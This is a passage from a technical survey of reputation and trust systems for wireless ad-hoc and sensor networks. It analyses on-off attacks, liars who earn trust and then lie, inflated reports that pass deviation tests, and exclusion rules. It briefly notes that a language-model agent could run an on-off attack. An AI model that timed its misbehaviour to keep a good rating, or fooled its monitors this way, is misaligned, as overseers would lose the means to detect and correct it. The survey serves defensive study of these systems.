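An on-off attacker exploits this delay. It behaves well until it has a good rating, misbehaves while the rating lasts, and then behaves well again. The attacker only needs to know when its rating is good, and a language-model agent could do this as well as a wireless node could.

Without fading, a node that has forwarded *g* packets for A can drop another 3*g* + 1 before its estimate reaches 0.75. After 1,000 successes, it can drop 3,001 in a row. With fading at u = 0.9, it can drop no more than 13 in a row. Fading limits the length of each burst, but it doesn't reduce the share of packets that the attacker can drop over time. With or without fading, the attacker can drop nearly 75% as long as it forwards enough in between to keep its estimate below the threshold.

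This limit is useful when every packet matters equally, but less so when one betrayal can be worth more than many honest transactions. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for 135,805 US dollars. Two of them had good ratings, acquired through honest sales and by rating each other favourably. The buyer became suspicious and the sale fell through just before completion, but nothing in their ratings had pointed to fraud. Jøsang and Ismail conclude that a reputation is an asset that its owner can cash in. Giving more weight to large sales makes it harder to build a good record from small ones, though it does not stop someone who first makes a few large honest sales.

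Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu (2005), in *TrustGuard*, try to make the attack more expensive. Their system is for peer-to-peer networks, and it lowers a peer's rating faster than it raises it. The reputation rating, which they call a trust value, runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. For each time interval, the system computes three quantities:

1. The current score, R, is the average of the feedback on the peer's transactions in that interval.
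2. The history, H, is a weighted average of the scores in a fixed number of earlier intervals.
3. The change, D, is R − H.

The rating is then *a*R + *b*H + *c*D, where *c* is larger when D is negative than when it is positive. In one experiment, *a* was 0.2 and *b* was 0.8, while *c* was 0.05 for improvements and 0.2 for declines. Under these settings, a peer with a perfect history that suddenly cheats in every transaction falls from 1 to 0.6 in the first interval, while a peer with the worst possible history that suddenly behaves perfectly rises only from 0 to 0.25. Srivatsa and colleagues say that the weight on declines should exceed the weight on history, which would make the fall much steeper, but in this experiment the weight on declines was 0.2 and the weight on history was 0.8.

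A rating can also give a peer's bad intervals more weight than its good ones. Srivatsa and colleagues compare a plain average of past scores with a pessimistic average that weights each score by its reciprocal. With nine scores of 1 and one of 0.1, the plain average is 0.91 and the pessimistic one is 0.53.

To compare designs, they define the attacker's cost as the average, over time, of its actual behaviour minus its rating. Behaving better than its rating raises the cost, and behaving worse lowers it. In their simulations of about 1,024 nodes, the cost was close to zero under a rating that did not adjust for changes in behaviour, because the good and bad periods cancelled out. When attackers changed their behaviour every 10 time units, histories of 5, 10 and 15 intervals gave costs in the ratio 0.63 : 1 : 3.02. The run with 15 intervals also gave the history more weight than the run with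 5, so the runs differed in more than the length of the history.

Of the four attack patterns tested, regular switching between good and bad behaviour took the attacker the least effort. Gradual, wave-like changes took 1.36 times as much, and the two patterns with random timing took more than twice as much. An attacker that knows how much history the system keeps can do better still by switching at exactly that interval, because the system will have discarded the record of the attacker's bad period by the time the good one ends.

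The obvious remedy is a longer history, but storing every score for every peer takes space. Srivatsa and colleagues keep averages over periods that double in length. The first covers the latest interval, the second covers the two before it, and the third covers the four before those. Eight numbers summarise about 256 intervals this way. The researchers tested this on a peer that switched between good and bad behaviour every 100 time units. With a history of 10 intervals, the peer recovered from 100 units of bad behaviour in 10 units of good behaviour. The longer summary prevented this, although a peer can still remove past bad behaviour from its record by behaving well for 256 intervals.

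Srivatsa and colleagues cite Chrysanthos Dellarocas's finding that adding older feedback to that from the most recent period brings no improvement. They object that his result assumes accurate feedback and rational participants. Their objection seems a good reason to keep some history in a wireless network, where the watchdog makes many errors. But a long history with heavier penalties for declines also harms an honest node that was temporarily overloaded, and the experiments on changing behaviour measured only the effect on attackers.

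### A framework for sensor networks

A sensor network consists of small, cheap devices that measure something in their surroundings, such as temperature or movement, and relay the results to a user by radio. *Trustworthy Sensor Networks* (Ganeriwal and Srivastava, 2004) proposes a reputation system for these networks that uses the Beta rating and is meant to detect false data as well as dropped packets. An attacker who physically captures a sensor can extract its keys, and the sensor's false readings will then pass a cryptographic check. A sensor can also report a wrong temperature because it is covered in mud.

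In their example, sensors A, B and C detect a car. A and B send their readings to C, which combines them with its own, calculates the car's position and sends the result through several relays to the user. An attacker who controls C can hide the car or report it in the wrong place, and one who controls A can send C a false position. A system that only checks whether nodes forward packets would detect neither attack.

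Each sensor in the framework therefore runs a watchdog with separate modules. One module can listen for forwarded packets, while others check whether a neighbour's readings and calculations are consistent with the rest of the data. The operator enables only the modules that an application needs, because each one uses energy, memory or processing time. The modules classify a neighbour's actions as cooperative or uncooperative, and the sensor uses these classifications to update its Beta rating of that neighbour. It then compares the rating's mean with a threshold to decide whether to cooperate. Ganeriwal and Srivastava call this mean "trust", but it is a reputation rating.

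Sensor networks suit reputation systems better than mobile ad-hoc networks do in several ways. Sensors mostly stay in place, so each one deals with the same few neighbours for most of its life and can collect many observations of them. Selfishness is not a concern either, because one owner typically runs the whole network and no sensor gains by saving its own battery in ways that harm the others. Ganeriwal and Srivastava treat faulty and malicious sensors alike, because both damage the results. They expect brief faults to have little effect on a rating that draws on many observations.

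Detection can still be slow, because sensors have little to observe in a network built to detect rare events, such as intrusions. This is a particular problem here because sensors start without trust in one another and must earn a good rating. Ganeriwal and Srivastava suggest sending trusted mobile devices through the network to stage events, so that sensors can observe their neighbours' responses. They also recognise that an attacker can wait until a sensor has a good reputation before capturing it. Many of the consistency checks also fail if the attacker controls most sensors in a neighbourhood. For these cases, they propose a few better-protected devices that periodically check the sensors around them.

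Ratings cannot detect some kinds of deception. If someone places a heater beside several temperature sensors, the sensors will all report accurately and agree with one another, but the user will get a misleading picture of the area. Ganeriwal and Srivastava suggest combining different kinds of sensor, such as temperature sensors, microphones and cameras, so that an attacker would have to manipulate what every kind measures.

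Their 2004 report describes the design but does not measure how well it works. A later article, *Reputation-based framework for high integrity sensor networks* (2008), covers tests on a small laboratory network of Mica2 motes (battery-powered sensor devices), in simulations and on data from field sensors. The 2004 report warns that a sensor that relies only on its own observations may take a very long time to reach a reliable rating, and that it cooperates with bad neighbours while it learns. The framework therefore also has sensors exchange what they have learned.

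## Using reports from other nodes

If A warns S that B drops packets, S can avoid B without first losing packets to it. The warning is most useful when S has never met B and so has no evidence of its own. But S then relies on A's honesty as well as on A's watchdog. A liar can accuse a node that behaves well or praise one that doesn't.

The kinds of reports nodes may share determine which of these lies can spread. Sharing only warnings prevents false praise, and sharing only praise prevents false accusations. Sharing nothing prevents both, but each node then has to discover every bad neighbour by itself. In 2002 and 2003, designers tried all three options for ad-hoc networks, and a fourth in which nodes share both good and bad observations and check what they hear.

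### Warnings between friends

*Performance Analysis of the CONFIDANT Protocol* (Buchegger and Le Boudec, 2002) starts from an example in Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, in which birds groom parasites off one another's heads. "Suckers" groom every bird, "cheats" accept grooming but never return it, and "grudgers" help any bird at first but then refuse those that did not return the favour. In Dawkins's simulation, the grudgers eventually win even if most birds are cheats at the start. However, each cheat can exploit each grudger once, so in a large network this can take a very long time. CONFIDANT ("Cooperation Of Nodes, Fairness In Dynamic Ad-hoc NeTworks") speeds up the process by letting nodes also learn from what happens to their neighbours and from warnings from other nodes.

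CONFIDANT adds four components to each node that runs DSR. Suppose B drops packets that A has sent it on behalf of S:

1. A's monitor, which works like a watchdog, notices that B has not forwarded them.
2. A's reputation system counts the failures. Once they exceed a threshold meant to rule out coincidences such as collisions, it worsens A's rating of B.
3. If the rating becomes intolerable, A's path manager deletes every route through B that A knows. It can also ignore B's own route requests.
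4. A's trust manager sends S a warning, called an ALARM message.

The ALARM message names A and B and gives the type of violation, the number of times it occurred, and whether the warning originated with A. S's trust manager accepts the accusation if S fully trusts A, or if several partly trusted nodes have made the same accusation and their trust levels add up to that of one fully trusted node. Buchegger and Le Boudec borrowed this rule from PGP, an encryption program whose users vouch for one another's keys.

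An accepted accusation worsens S's rating of B, but by less than a failure S observes in its neighbourhood. A failure S experiences itself counts most. Buchegger and Le Boudec give no values for these weights. They assume that users set up each node's list of friends by hand, and leave open how nodes could find friends on their own. CONFIDANT, like the watchdog, does not count good behaviour.

To test the system, Buchegger and Le Boudec simulated up to 50 nodes for 900 seconds in a one-kilometre square. The nodes moved at up to 20 metres per second and had a radio range of 250 metres. With ten streams of traffic and about a third of the nodes refusing to forward, these nodes dropped the following average numbers of packets per run:

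| | Plain DSR | With CONFIDANT |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nodes, constant motion | 552 | 31 |
| 10 nodes, 600-second pauses | 1,309 | 59 |
| 50 nodes, constant motion | 2,836 | 119 |
| 50 nodes, 600-second pauses | 1,354 | 5.5 |

In a busier network with 30 streams, 15 of the 50 nodes misbehaved. Those 15 dropped less than 3% of packets with CONFIDANT and around 70% without it.

The claim that CONFIDANT can cope with 60% of nodes misbehaving comes from runs with 50 nodes in constant motion. About 80% of packets arrived when all nodes behaved well. With CONFIDANT, this share held steady until 40% of nodes misbehaved and was only slightly lower at 60%. At 90%, CONFIDANT no longer helped. Even when every node refused to forward, about 20% of packets arrived because some senders were within range of their receivers.

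The 60% figure comes from runs in which misbehaving nodes dropped packets but did not send false warnings. Every well-behaved node counted as a friend of the source, which Buchegger and Le Boudec call an almost ideal case. The figure also depends on how many other routes were available, because only 20 good nodes remained to relay packets when 60% misbehaved.

Buchegger and Le Boudec compared the complete system with plain DSR, so their results do not separate the effect of the warnings from that of each node's own observations. ALARM messages made up less than 3% of routing messages, but this overhead figure leaves out the extra route searches that follow an accusation. Such searches caused most of the overhead in Marti and colleagues' simulations.

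CONFIDANT has no defence against a friend that sends false reports. One fully trusted node, or enough partly trusted ones acting together, can make S distrust any other node.

### Passing on only praise

Michiardi and Molva, in *CORE*, remove this danger by never letting nodes pass on negative ratings. Their companion paper, *Prevention of Denial of Service attacks and Selfishness* (2002), explains the mechanism. Each node scores its observations of a neighbour from −1 to +1 and averages them. When a node searches for a route, the reply contains a list of the nodes that helped to find it. Every node that the reply passes through on its way back raises its ratings of the listed nodes, so positive reports need no separate messages.

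Nodes keep separate ratings for routing and packet forwarding and combine them into one. Michiardi and Molva recommend giving forwarding more weight, because forwarding failures do more damage to the network. The weighting matters for nodes that join routes and then drop the data, since they earn positive reports each time they help to find a route. Their immediate neighbours can observe the dropped packets and correct their ratings of these nodes, but nodes further away receive only the positive reports.

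A node could also invent praise. Michiardi and Molva argue that a node would gain nothing by doing so as long as misbehaving nodes do not collude. Buchegger and Le Boudec object that false praise can make a misbehaving node harder to detect. They add that even honest praise does not help a node tell a bad node from one that has just joined, since neither has a good record. In their view, positive ratings are better suited to markets, where a buyer wants to find the best seller, than to ad-hoc networks, where the aim is to isolate bad nodes.

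CORE allows one kind of negative message. When a node refuses to serve another because of that node's bad rating, it broadcasts the refusal to its neighbours, which check their own ratings of the rejected node. If those ratings are good, they lower their rating of the node that refused. This deters nodes from inventing excuses to refuse service, but it can also penalise the first node to detect a real offender.

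In CORE, Michiardi and Molva give older observations more weight than recent ones, which is the opposite of fading. They want to protect nodes that fail briefly because of a broken link or a weak battery. The same rule also lets a node that has built a good record exploit it for longer. Their paper contains no simulation results, so it provides no evidence on how quickly CORE detects misbehaviour.

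### Doing without reports

Bansal and Baker designed OCEAN to find out how well nodes can do without exchanging ratings. An OCEAN node rates only its neighbours, and only by how they handle packets it has sent them. It ignores a neighbour's refusal to forward another node's packets, because the neighbour may be punishing that node for misbehaviour. CONFIDANT counts such refusals, so it can treat punishment as misbehaviour.

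OCEAN nodes share accusations only through route requests. A node that passes on a request adds a list of the neighbours it considers faulty, and any node that receives the request discards it if the route so far includes a node on the list. An accusation therefore affects only requests that pass through the accuser, and it does not change any other node's ratings.

Bansal and Baker compared OCEAN with a variant called SEC-HAND, in which nodes also broadcast accusations. A node that overhears an accusation immediately adds the accused node to its own list of faulty nodes. They simulated a network of 40 nodes in an area of 1,500 by 300 metres, where ten of the nodes joined routes and dropped the data.

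In a fast-moving network, SEC-HAND achieved higher throughput than OCEAN when nodes tolerated many failures before classifying a neighbour as faulty, because a node could learn about bad nodes before meeting them. OCEAN did better when nodes tolerated few failures, because SEC-HAND spread the watchdogs' mistakes through the network. With the best threshold for each system, OCEAN could outperform SEC-HAND even when all nodes moved constantly, but SEC-HAND worked well over a wider range of thresholds in these conditions. In a separate comparison, OCEAN kept 90% of the original throughput when a quarter of the nodes misbehaved.

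OCEAN did little to reduce the throughput of misbehaving nodes, which also ran OCEAN and used it to avoid one another. SEC-HAND reduced their throughput more because their bad reputations spread faster.

The comparison is weaker evidence against reports than it first appears. SEC-HAND nodes accept every accusation at once, while CONFIDANT nodes take the sender into account and give accusations less weight than their own experience. The results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 1.35 times the average in fast-moving networks. With 20 runs, each average has a standard error of about 30%, so only large differences between the two systems are meaningful, unless Bansal and Baker used the same random movements for both. Still, the simulations illustrate that unchecked reports can do harm even when no node lies, because mistakes spread too.

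### Checking reports against one's own ratings

Buchegger and Le Boudec's robust system of 2003 replaced CONFIDANT's reputation system and trust manager. It uses both good and bad reports and does not need a list of friends. Each node keeps three pairs of counts for every other node of interest. The first pair records only what the node has observed itself. The second is its reputation rating, a Beta rating that also includes the reports it has accepted. The third is its trust rating, which counts how often the other node's reports contradicted its own ratings and how often they did not. In a network of 50 nodes, each node therefore stores at most 294 numbers.

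Every 10 seconds, each node broadcasts its first-hand counts to the nodes within range, which do not forward them. It never publishes its ratings. If nodes repeated what they had heard, node A's observation could return to A through several others and look like independent confirmation. *Coping with False Accusations in Misbehavior Reputation Systems for Mobile Ad-hoc Networks* (Buchegger and Le Boudec, 2003) also includes simulations of nodes that passed on hearsay. Those nodes detected bad nodes faster than under any other rule, but Buchegger and Le Boudec rejected the method because the evidence was not independent.

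When S receives A's counts for B, it does the following:

1. S calculates B's failure rate from A's counts and compares it with S's own estimate. This is the deviation test, which some designers have since reused for language-model agents. The report fails if the difference is at least *d*, which is 0.5 in the simulations.
2. S adds the result to its trust rating of A, whether or not it goes on to use the report.
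3. S accepts the report if it passed the test. It also accepts a report that failed if it already trusts A, which in the simulations means that A's estimated rate of false reports is below 0.25.
4. S multiplies the counts in an accepted report by a small weight *w*, here 0.1, and adds them to its own rating of B.

Suppose S's rating of B is (2, 8), which means an estimated failure rate of 0.2. S does not yet trust A.

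| A's report on B | Reported failure rate | Difference from 0.2 | Result | S's new rating of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 4) | 0.6 | 0.4 | Accepted | (2.6, 8.4) |
| (9, 1) | 0.9 | 0.7 | Rejected | (2, 8) |

The accepted report raises S's estimate from 0.20 to about 0.24. If S had trusted A, it would have accepted the second report too, and the estimate would have risen to 0.26.

Accepted reports have this little influence only when their counts are small. The deviation test checks the reported rate but not the number of observations behind it. With the fading factor of 0.999 that Buchegger and Le Boudec use, an honest node's counts can add up to nearly 1,000, so a liar can claim almost as many without standing out. A report of (600, 400) has the same failure rate as (6, 4), so it also passes the test, but it changes S's rating to (62, 48) and the estimate to 0.56. A second report of (990,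 5) then passes as well and raises the estimate to 0.77, above the misbehaviour threshold of 0.75, so two lies would be enough to condemn B. Limiting the total count of a single report would prevent this, but it would also weaken honest reports based on many observations.

The test does not protect nodes that S has not yet observed. S starts with a rating of (1, 1) for a stranger, so its estimate is 0.5. No report with both counts above zero can differ from this by as much as 0.5, so S accepts all such reports. If a liar reports counts of (101, 1), S's rating becomes (11.1, 1.1), and S classifies the stranger as misbehaving before observing it. Honest reports that contradict this rating would then fail the test and damage their senders' trust ratings. A smaller tolerance would block the most extreme lies about strangers, but it would also block the most informative honest reports.

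Reports gain further influence through repetition, because each node publishes its complete record every time and S counts the same observations again at each broadcast. After ten broadcasts of an unchanged record, A's observations weigh about as much as S's own. Nodes could avoid this by counting only the changes since the last exchange, but then they would have to store each neighbour's previous report. Buchegger and Le Boudec tested both methods and found little difference in detection time.

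### The first witness against a node

The deviation test assumes that a report far from S's own opinion is probably false. This assumption fails when a node has just changed its behaviour. Suppose B has forwarded packets reliably for a long time, so S's rating of B is (2, 98), and B then starts to drop everything. E, a new neighbour of B, sees it drop ten packets in a row and reports (11, 1). The report gives a failure rate of 0.92, while S's estimate is 0.02, so S rejects the report and lowers its trust rating of E, although E told the truth.

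Now suppose A had seen B forward 100 packets before it observed the same ten failures. A reports (11, 101), a failure rate of about 0.1. S accepts this report, but its estimate rises only from 0.02 to 0.03. The test therefore rejects clear evidence from the new neighbour but accepts diluted evidence from the old one. S can learn from E's report only if it already trusts E, which is a good reason for Buchegger and Le Boudec's exception for trusted reporters.

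Buchegger and Le Boudec also decided that nodes should not punish a node with a bad trust rating. S doesn't know how B really behaves, so it can only compare a report with what it and others already believe. Even if S could test B, the result would not prove that an earlier report was false, since B might have changed since the report. They point out that some node must be the first to see another misbehave, and that its report will differ from the general opinion. Punishing that node would discourage the reports that the system needs most. They criticise a scheme by Paul and Westhoff on these grounds, because it treats a lone accuser as the offender.

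An untrusted node can therefore still use the network, and S accepts any of that node's reports that pass the test. This leniency also benefits nodes that lie, which lose influence but still receive service.

A more patient liar can first earn S's trust, a strategy that Buchegger and Le Boudec call intoxication in their 2004 paper. The liar needs no observations of its own, since it can repeat what others have reported. In the 2003 simulations, S would trust a new reporter after at most three reports that matched S's ratings. Losing trust takes much longer. With a fading factor of 0.999, S would continue to trust a node with a long honest record until nearly 290 of its reports in a row had failed the deviation test, and would accept those reports in the meantime.

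Buchegger and Le Boudec name two limits on this attack. Fading gives recent lies more weight than earlier honest reports, although very slowly with a fading factor of 0.999. The liar's early honest reports also strengthen accurate ratings, which its later lies have to overcome. This second limit protects nodes that the liar has reported on honestly, but not nodes that are new to S.

A liar can also distort its reports just enough to pass the test. Buchegger and Le Boudec expect the effect to be very small, because such a report is close to what S already believes. Their argument holds when the report claims a modest number of observations, but not when the liar fabricates hundreds.

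### What the simulations measured

Buchegger and Le Boudec first tried the deviation test without trust ratings, in a simplified model with no radio transmissions. They placed 25, 49 or 100 nodes on a grid, where each could observe up to eight neighbours. The nodes observed one another ten times, exchanged their counts and then moved. They repeated this until every node had detected every misbehaving node. One observation in a hundred was wrong.

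In the example runs that they plot, the slowest detections took roughly 300 observations with 25 nodes, 1,000 with 49 and 2,500 with 100. Detection was slowest with first-hand evidence alone. Reports that passed the deviation test shortened the average detection time considerably and the longest times even more. The benefit grew with the size of the network, since a node in a larger network was more likely to hear about another before meeting it. With few liars, detection was nearly as fast as when all reports were honest. It slowed as the number of liars increased, but remained faster than with first-hand evidence alone.

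In these example networks, between 54% and 92% of the nodes misbehaved and between 45% and 60% lied, so they provide little evidence about a network with a few bad members.

Nodes that accepted every report, including the lies, also detected misbehaviour faster than nodes that used none, but they made many false accusations. In the plotted results, the number of false accusations reached about 300 when nodes accepted every report, and only about 15 when they used the deviation test.

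Buchegger and Le Boudec tested three kinds of lie. Some liars swapped the counts of failures and successes, some raised a good node's failure count by 20%, and some raised a bad node's success count by 20%. Only the swapped counts led nodes to condemn innocent ones. This is weak evidence about subtle lies, because a good node has very few failures to exaggerate. If it has 1 failure and 101 successes, the liar reports 1.2 failures, and the failure rate stays at about 1%.

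Buchegger and Le Boudec then tested the complete system with trust ratings in a radio simulation with up to 50 nodes. Reports shortened detection even when half the nodes published swapped counts. To measure the effect of the checks, they compared nodes that trusted only reporters with a good trust rating with nodes that trusted everyone and therefore accepted every report. The first group condemned fewer good nodes and cleared fewer bad ones. Its error rates also hardly changed as the share of liars rose from 10% to 50% and then to 90%. They show these results in charts without stating the rates, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

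The misbehaving nodes in both sets of simulations were bad from the start. No node turned bad after a long period of good behaviour, so no first witness had to make a truthful report that contradicted a long and accurate record. The measured speed-up applies only to finding nodes that misbehave from the start.

### How much lying the deviation test withstands

The simulations cover only particular mixtures of liars and honest nodes. In *Analysis of a Reputation System for Mobile Ad-Hoc Networks with Liars*, Mundinger and Le Boudec calculate how much lying it takes to corrupt a rating. They leave out the trust ratings because further simulations had suggested that the deviation test performs nearly as well without them.

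In their model, one honest node, S, rates another node, B. A fraction *q* of B's actions are good, such as forwarding a packet. A fraction *x* of the evidence S receives about B consists of lies, and the rest is S's own observations. Every lie is a report that B never forwards anything. S accepts a lie only if its own estimate of B's forwarding rate is no higher than the tolerance *d*, and then adds *w* to its count of B's failures.

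Suppose S already thinks so badly of B that it accepts every lie. On average, each piece of evidence then adds (1 − *x*)*q* to B's successes and (1 − *x*)(1 − *q*) + *xw* to its failures. S's estimate of B's forwarding rate settles at

(1 − *x*)*q* / (1 − *x* + *xw*)

If this value is above *d*, S will start to reject the lies on the way there, and its own observations will bring the estimate back to the true rate. If the value is *d* or lower, the lies keep the estimate low enough for further lies to pass. Setting the value equal to *d* and solving for *x* gives the critical share of lies:

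*x* = (*q* − *d*) / (*q* − *d* + *wd*)

The critical share is one half for a node that forwards 80% of packets, with *d* = 0.4 and *w* = 1. It falls to one third if a lie counts twice as much as an observation.

Mundinger and Le Boudec checked this with 100 simulations of 100,000 steps for each setting. With a critical share of one half, S's estimate approached the true rate of 0.8 and stayed near it when 20%, 40% or 45% of the evidence was false, even if S started with the worst possible opinion of B. When 55% or more of the evidence was false, the estimate alternated between the true rate and a false one, which was 0.16 with 80% lies. S could escape the false estimate because old lies faded, but it spent more time there as the share of lies rose.

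The formula requires *q* to be greater than *d*. If B forwards no more than a fraction *d* of its packets, the test cannot filter out the lies, and B will look even worse than it is. For false praise, B's failure rate takes the place of *q* in the formula. The test can therefore block both kinds of lie only if B's forwarding rate and failure rate are both above *d*. A node that almost always forwards cannot meet this condition, but exaggerated praise for it does little harm.

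A smaller tolerance makes the rating more robust, but S then discards more honest reports, which slows detection. Mundinger and Le Boudec recommend the largest tolerance that still gives the required accuracy.

With the 2003 system's settings, *d* = 0.5 and *w* = 0.1, the formula gives a critical share of about 91% for a node that forwards 99% of packets. This result treats each lie as a single observation, but a report in the 2003 system contains a whole record. An invented record of 100 failures, multiplied by 0.1, still adds 10 failures to B's rating, so the effective weight is 10 and the critical share falls to about 9%.

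The model also assumes that S gets the same proportion of its information about B from direct observation, however low B's rating is. In a working network, S stops sending packets through B once it classifies B as misbehaving. S then has few observations of its own to correct the rating, and lies make up a growing share of what it learns about B.

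## Avoiding, excluding and readmitting nodes

Once S classifies B as misbehaving, it can route its own packets around B, refuse to carry packets that come from B, or warn other nodes so they do the same. The pathrater only avoids suspects, while CONFIDANT and OCEAN also refuse suspects' traffic. OCEAN nodes reject even packets that B appears to be forwarding for other nodes. *Cooperation in Mobile Ad Hoc Networks* (Hu, 2005) explains that B could otherwise disguise its own packets as another node's.

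Buchegger and Le Boudec give three reasons for isolating a node: it limits the damage the node can do, gives the others better service, and gives every node an incentive to behave well. Routing around the node is enough for the first two, but the node has a reason to change only if others refuse to serve it.

### Why avoidance can reward a dropper

Buttyán and Hubaux (2002), in *Stimulating Cooperation in Self-Organizing Mobile Ad Hoc Networks*, calculate that if packets need five hops on average, about 80% of the energy nodes spend on sending goes to forwarding other nodes' packets. If B drops every packet it is asked to relay and its neighbours respond only by avoiding it, B no longer has to relay anything, and the others still carry its packets. This is what a selfish owner wants, and Buchegger and Le Boudec object that the pathrater therefore rewards and reinforces misbehaviour.

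The objection that avoidance rewards misbehaving nodes applies only to selfish ones. A broken node gains nothing from being avoided, and an overloaded one may recover sooner. Cutting off a malicious node's service may not deter its operator, whose aim is to do damage, and avoidance already routes packets around the node. Avoidance is also safer when the watchdog is wrong, because a falsely accused node can still send its own packets. In a network with a single owner, such as a sensor network, there is little reason to exclude nodes as well. Exclusion becomes necessary when users control their own devices and can save power by refusing to forward packets.

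Anantvalee and Wu, in *Reputation-based System for Encouraging the Cooperation of Nodes*, compared avoiding selfish nodes with also refusing to serve them. They simulated 50 nodes that moved at up to 10 metres per second in a one-kilometre square. Avoidance alone delivered the largest share of all the packets that nodes had to send, but selfish nodes benefited as well. The full system, in which nodes also exchanged ratings and refused to serve selfish nodes, delivered less overall, but selfish nodes had a lower delivery rate than cooperative ones. The difference was 25 percentage points when 5% of nodes were selfish and 15 points when half were.

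Anantvalee and Wu conclude that a rational node would choose to cooperate. Their results do not establish this, because they measured packet delivery but not battery life. A user might accept a delivery rate 15 points lower if the battery lasted much longer.

### When exclusion makes cooperation pay

Exclusion deters a selfish node only if the service it would lose is worth more than the energy it saves before the other nodes exclude it. A simple model shows how quickly they must exclude it.

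Suppose that in each round a node gains *b* when others carry its packets and spends *c* on carrying theirs. After each round, there is a probability δ, the continuation factor, that the node will still need the network in the next one. A node that always cooperates can expect a total of

(*b* − *c*)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = (*b* − *c*) / (1 − δ)

A node that never forwards gains *b* in every round until the others expel it after *k* rounds, and nothing after that. Its expected total is

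*b*(1 − δ^*k*) / (1 − δ)

Cooperation pays if the first total is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

δ^*k* ≥ *c*/*b*

If *b* is 4 and *c* is 1, then δ^*k* must be at least 0.25. With δ = 0.95, a node stays for 20 rounds on average, and the others can take up to 27 rounds to expel it. With δ = 0.9, the average stay is 10 rounds and the limit is 13.

These limits can be compared with the time a Beta rating takes to detect misbehaviour. With a fading factor of 0.99, it takes 138 failures to classify a node with a long good record as misbehaving. If each round consists of one observed packet, cooperation is then worthwhile only if δ is at least about 0.99, so the node must expect to need this neighbour for another 100 packets or so. In a fast-moving network, many neighbours would not stay in range that long.

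The model is only an illustration. It assumes that expulsion is permanent, that the others never expel an honest node, and that an expelled node cannot return under a new identity (whitewashing). It also assumes that a selfish node drops everything until the others expel it, but an on-off attacker can avoid expulsion by staying below the misbehaviour threshold.

False accusations make cooperation less rewarding. Suppose an honest node has a 1% chance per round of being wrongly expelled. With *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and δ = 0.95, its expected total falls from 60 to about 50. The others must then expel a selfish node within 19 rounds instead of 27 for cooperation to be the better choice. A more sensitive watchdog may therefore fail to strengthen the incentive to cooperate if it also falsely accuses more honest nodes.

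A network can guard against false accusations by requiring several accusers. In LARS, a system Hu proposes, a node that detects misbehaviour can spread a warning only after *m* of the suspect's neighbours, including the detecting node, have signed it. The designer sets *m* one higher than the largest number of malicious nodes expected in any neighbourhood, so at least one signer should be honest. This stops a small group of liars from spreading a false warning, but a true warning also fails to spread when fewer than *m* neighbours have seen enough of the misbehaviour to sign it.

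### Retaliation when observations are wrong

A node can also punish misbehaviour without expelling anyone. Under tit for tat, each of two nodes forwards the other's packet in the first round, then copies what it saw the other do in the previous round. BitTorrent's rule for exchanging files follows a similar principle.

Strict tit for tat fails when a watchdog makes mistakes. Suppose nodes A and B both forward each other's packets, but A fails to hear B's transmission. A drops B's packet in the next round. B sees this and drops A's packet in the round after that, and the two keep alternating, although neither started out selfish. If either later fails to hear another forwarded packet, both will drop everything from then on.

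If a watchdog can miss a forwarded packet but never mistakes a dropped packet for a forwarded one, nothing in the rule restores cooperation. If each node misses a forwarded packet with probability *e*, the expected share of packets that nodes still forward after *n* rounds is (1 − *e*)^*n*. This share falls below half after seven rounds with an error rate of 10%, and after only 69 rounds with an error rate of 1%.

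A more generous rule would ignore as many failures as the watchdog is expected to report by mistake, but the designer then has to know its error rate. If the allowance is too small, honest nodes still retaliate against each other, and if it is too large, selfish nodes can drop some packets without retaliation.

Jaramillo and Srikant (2007), in *DARWIN*, take a different approach. They build on a strategy called contrite tit for tat, in which each node has a good or bad standing:

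1. Both nodes start in good standing.
2. A node enters bad standing if it appears to drop a packet that the strategy required it to forward.
3. A node drops the other's packet only if its own standing is good and the other's is bad.
4. A node in bad standing regains good standing by forwarding.

Suppose again that A fails to notice that B forwarded a packet. B is now in bad standing, so A drops B's next packet. The strategy allows this, and A stays in good standing. B does not retaliate, because it is in bad standing. It forwards A's packet and regains good standing, and both nodes then cooperate again, with one of B's packets lost.

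DARWIN applies the same idea to rates of dropping. Node A compares node B's apparent departure from the strategy with its own. If B's is larger, A drops a share of B's packets proportional to the difference. Otherwise, A forwards everything. When both watchdogs miss a tenth of forwarded packets, the two errors cancel out and neither node retaliates, so DARWIN doesn't need an exact estimate of the error rate.

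Jaramillo and Srikant use game theory to prove that DARWIN can achieve full cooperation despite imperfect observations and that it resists collusion, and they support the analysis with simulations. The proofs concern selfish nodes that respond to incentives, so they don't cover a broken node or one whose owner wants to disrupt the network.

The method also needs more information than tit for tat does. B can treat a punishment as deserved only if it has information that A observed it misbehaving, so neighbours have to report their observations to each other, which again makes false reports possible. The method also has difficulty when nodes make errors at different rates. If A is surrounded by heavy traffic and B is not, A will miss more of B's transmissions than B misses of A's, and A would then drop some of B's packets even though B forwards everything.

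### Letting nodes return

An ad-hoc network needs its members as relays, so permanently excluding a node hurts everyone. Hu therefore argues that punishment should be temporary. An engineer may also have repaired a broken node since it was excluded, and some excluded nodes never misbehaved.

A node that receives no packets cannot show that it has improved. CORE is meant to readmit excluded nodes that behave well, but Buchegger and Le Boudec point out that these nodes have no opportunity to behave well and so remain excluded. They expect fading to solve this in their own system, but fading alone does not change the estimated failure rate of a node that nobody observes, so some other rule has to readmit it.

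The simplest rule is a timeout followed by a fresh start. This gives an attacker the whole detection delay again each time. Suppose it drops everything for *k* rounds, spends *T* rounds excluded, and then repeats the cycle. Its average gain is *bk*/(*k* + *T*) per round, while a cooperative node gains *b* − *c*. For a node that values future rounds as much as the present one, cooperation pays if

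*T* ≥ *kc* / (*b* − *c*)

With *b* = 4 and *c* = 1, exclusion must last at least a third as long as detection took. A node that expects to leave soon values future service less, so deterring it takes a longer exclusion. Even if exclusion lasts long enough to deter a rational node, a malicious one can return after every timeout and do the same damage.

In OCEAN, a node removes a neighbour from the list of faulty nodes after a fixed period of inactivity but leaves the neighbour's rating unchanged. A readmitted neighbour with a rating of −42 therefore goes back on the list after one failure, whereas under the default scoring one that started again from 0 could drop 21 packets in a row before its rating fell below −40.

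This limits what an attacker gains from each return, but it makes returning harder for honest nodes too. If the observer misses one forwarded packet in ten, an honest node with a rating of −42 has about a one in three chance of being listed again within its first four packets. Buchegger and Le Boudec propose a similar measure, which they call secondary response, in which a node remembers which others have misbehaved and applies a stricter threshold to them. They compare this to the immune system, which responds faster to an infection it has had before.

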